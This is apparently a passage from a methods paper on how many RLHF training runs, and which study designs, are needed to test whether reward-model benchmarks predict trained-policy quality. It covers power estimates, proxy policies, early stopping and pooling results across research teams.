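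Sixty runs are enough to detect a moderate correlation and estimate it roughly. They consist of one run for each of 46 reward models, ten repeats to measure seed noise, and four controls: reversed preferences, random scores, length only and a reward model known to work. The 46 single runs give 81% power to detect a true correlation of 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.7, seed noise should lower the measured one to about 0.57, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.74. Using the repeats to correct for this noise gives an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.91. The main outcome should be an average over tasks selected in advance, with a model judge as a second outcome. The result applies to only one starting policy and one training method. Sixty runs can't settle which of two similar metrics is better, because the power to distinguish a metric with a correlation of 0.7 from one with 0.5 is only about 50%.

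Two hundred runs are enough to compare metrics and test whether the result carries over to another policy. With 87 reward models, a study has about 80% power for each policy to show that a metric with a 0.7 correlation with policy quality beats one with a 0.5 correlation. The interval around a measured correlation of 0.57 is 0.41 to 0.70. Each policy needs three controls, and the random-score control can be dropped. Few teams will find 87 suitable public reward models, and training 60 new ones adds at least 3,840 GPU-hours. The new models should come from as many families as possible.

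This plan can also include human votes on some of the policies. Frick and colleagues had each policy take part in about 2,000 pairwise comparisons. At that rate, 20 policies need about 20,000 votes, and all 174 in the main analysis need about 177,000. Votes on a random subset of 20 are enough to check whether the cheaper outcome broadly agrees with human votes.

If each run were as large as Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the middle plan would take most of the compute that their whole project used. Many teams have to choose between 17 large runs and several hundred small ones, so it matters whether small runs lead to the same conclusion as large ones.

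### Smaller policies

Using a small policy assumes that the reward models which train it well would also train the policy of interest well. The gains published by Shang and colleagues allow a test. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the gains of two language models across the same 13 reward models:

| | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
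| Llama 1B | | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 1B | | | −0.23 |

The smaller Llama model is a fairly good substitute for the larger one and needs half as many GPUs. OLMo is a poor substitute for either. One reason is internlm2-1_8b-reward, which was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst for the other three models. Without it, the correlation between OLMo and the larger Llama model rises from 0.13 to 0.44.

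A substitute's lineage therefore seems to matter more than its size. But the 0.78 has an interval of 0.33 to 0.94, and both Llama models are small, so it is weak evidence about a policy with 70 billion parameters. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning judge did better in only one setting, which used the smallest policy, so a study that used only that policy would have reached the opposite conclusion.

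Ma and colleagues chose a policy with half a billion parameters so that any improvement would come from the reward model rather than the policy's own ability. That makes the experiment more sensitive, but very small policies make crude mistakes that even a weak reward model can detect. Before relying on a small policy, researchers can train the larger one with five or six of the reward models that span the range of results. That is enough to show whether the reward models' ranking reverses with the larger policy, but not to confirm that the two rankings closely match.

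### Shorter runs

Comparing policies after a short run means assuming that further training would not change their ranking. *EnGRICH*, for example, compared its four reward models after only 100 GRPO steps each, which may favour reward models that improve the policy quickly.

Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a reasoning judge that had learned from gold labels and another with the same judge before that training. The trained judge's policy was far ahead when it peaked at a gold rating of 803. Late in training, at step 460, it had fallen to 501, slightly behind the untrained judge's policy at 542. A study's ranking of the two judges would therefore depend on when it stopped training the policies.

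Shorter runs are safe for developers who will also train briefly. Developers who plan to train longer can check the ranking with little extra compute by running a few reward models, including the apparent best and worst, for three or four times as long. If their order changes, the short runs may not show which reward models are best for longer training. Raychev and colleagues evaluated the policy every ten steps, and researchers with a record like that can see when a ranking settles without doing any more training.

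### Best-of-N for all, training for some

Researchers can test every reward model with best-of-N and train policies with only some of them. Combining the two results can improve the estimate if best-of-N predicts the outcome of training. Let R be the correlation between the two outcomes among reward models with equal metric scores. If researchers test N reward models with best-of-N and train policies with a random n of them, the study is worth about

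n / (1 − R² + R² · n/N)

trained reward models. With 120 tested and 30 trained, that is 58 if R is 0.8 but only 32 if R is 0.3.

The evidence suggests that R is often low for PPO. In the scores published by Malik and colleagues, the best-of-16 and PPO averages correlate at 0.85 across all 17 reward models, but this is because both are low for the three models trained on flipped labels. Without those three, the correlation falls to −0.54, and it is −0.11 among the nine decent ones, so the best-of-16 scores didn't help rank the remaining models by their PPO results.

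A simulated experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows the same problem. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives performed similarly in best-of-N with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. When the same policy was trained with PPO, two of the three reward models quickly lowered the answers' gold-model scores. Best-of-N chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, so it can't reveal a reward model's errors on answers that appear only after training.

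Best-of-N is therefore a good way to remove broken reward models before training, but it can't replace the training runs unless the developer will only ever use best-of-N. Such a developer needs no training runs and can test 100 or more reward models.

Choosing which reward models to train with can save more than best-of-N does. Suppose researchers score a large group on the metric and train only with reward models from the top and bottom quarters. The wider spread raises an expected correlation of 0.5 to about 0.62, so training with 18 of these reward models gives the same statistical power as training with 29 chosen at random. This assumes that the outcome rises linearly with the metric, but the plateau in Malik and colleagues' PPO results suggests it may not. Including a few reward models from the middle tests the assumption. Researchers should also report how they chose the sample, because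 0.62 overstates the correlation in the whole group.

### Stopping early

Stopping a run early saves compute when its policy has clearly collapsed. Researchers should set the rule in advance, for example a fixed drop below the starting policy at two evaluations in a row, and count the run as a failure instead of removing it. Stopping a run because it trails another is riskier. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy that was behind for most of training ended up ahead.

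Researchers can also stop the whole study early once the answer is clear, but testing at the 5% level both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a standard remedy from medical trials, requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end. With 60 reward models, one run each, a true correlation of 0.7 and the seed noise assumed above, the study has a 72% chance of stopping after 30 runs.

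Stopping early saves runs only if the goal is to test whether a link exists, not to measure how strong it is. After 30 runs, a correlation of 0.57 still has a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77, and studies that stop because the correlation is high tend to overestimate it. The first 30 reward models must also be a random half of the sample, not the ones that were easiest to set up.

### Pooling runs across groups

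Several teams can split the training runs and lose little precision, provided the true correlation is the same in each team's study. If four teams each train policies with 15 reward models, combining their Fisher-transformed correlations gives a standard error of 0.144, compared with 0.132 for one study of 60 reward models.

The assumption of equal correlations is doubtful because teams use different policies, methods and outcomes. If the true correlations differ between teams with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the z scale, the standard error of the average rises to 0.21, the same as one team would get with about 26 reward models. But the average then covers several settings, and the differences between teams show how well the result generalizes, which no single study can measure.

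Teams that introduce a new reward model already do much of the training this test needs, because they often train a few policies to show that their model works. For example, *EnGRICH* trains four and *R-Align* trains seven. A correlation from only four reward models is nearly useless on its own, because its standard error after Fisher transformation is 1. But ten such studies together contain 40 policies. Subtracting each study's average from its metric scores and outcomes leaves 30 independent comparisons, which is enough for a useful estimate if the outcomes are on a common scale.

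Pooling results would work best if teams agreed to compute the same metric on the same pairs and report every policy they trained, including failures. Each team could also train with two shared public reward models to show how much the training setup changes the outcome. A pooled correlation may still partly reflect how much effort went into each reward model, because teams that introduce a reward model in a paper design it to beat that paper's baselines.
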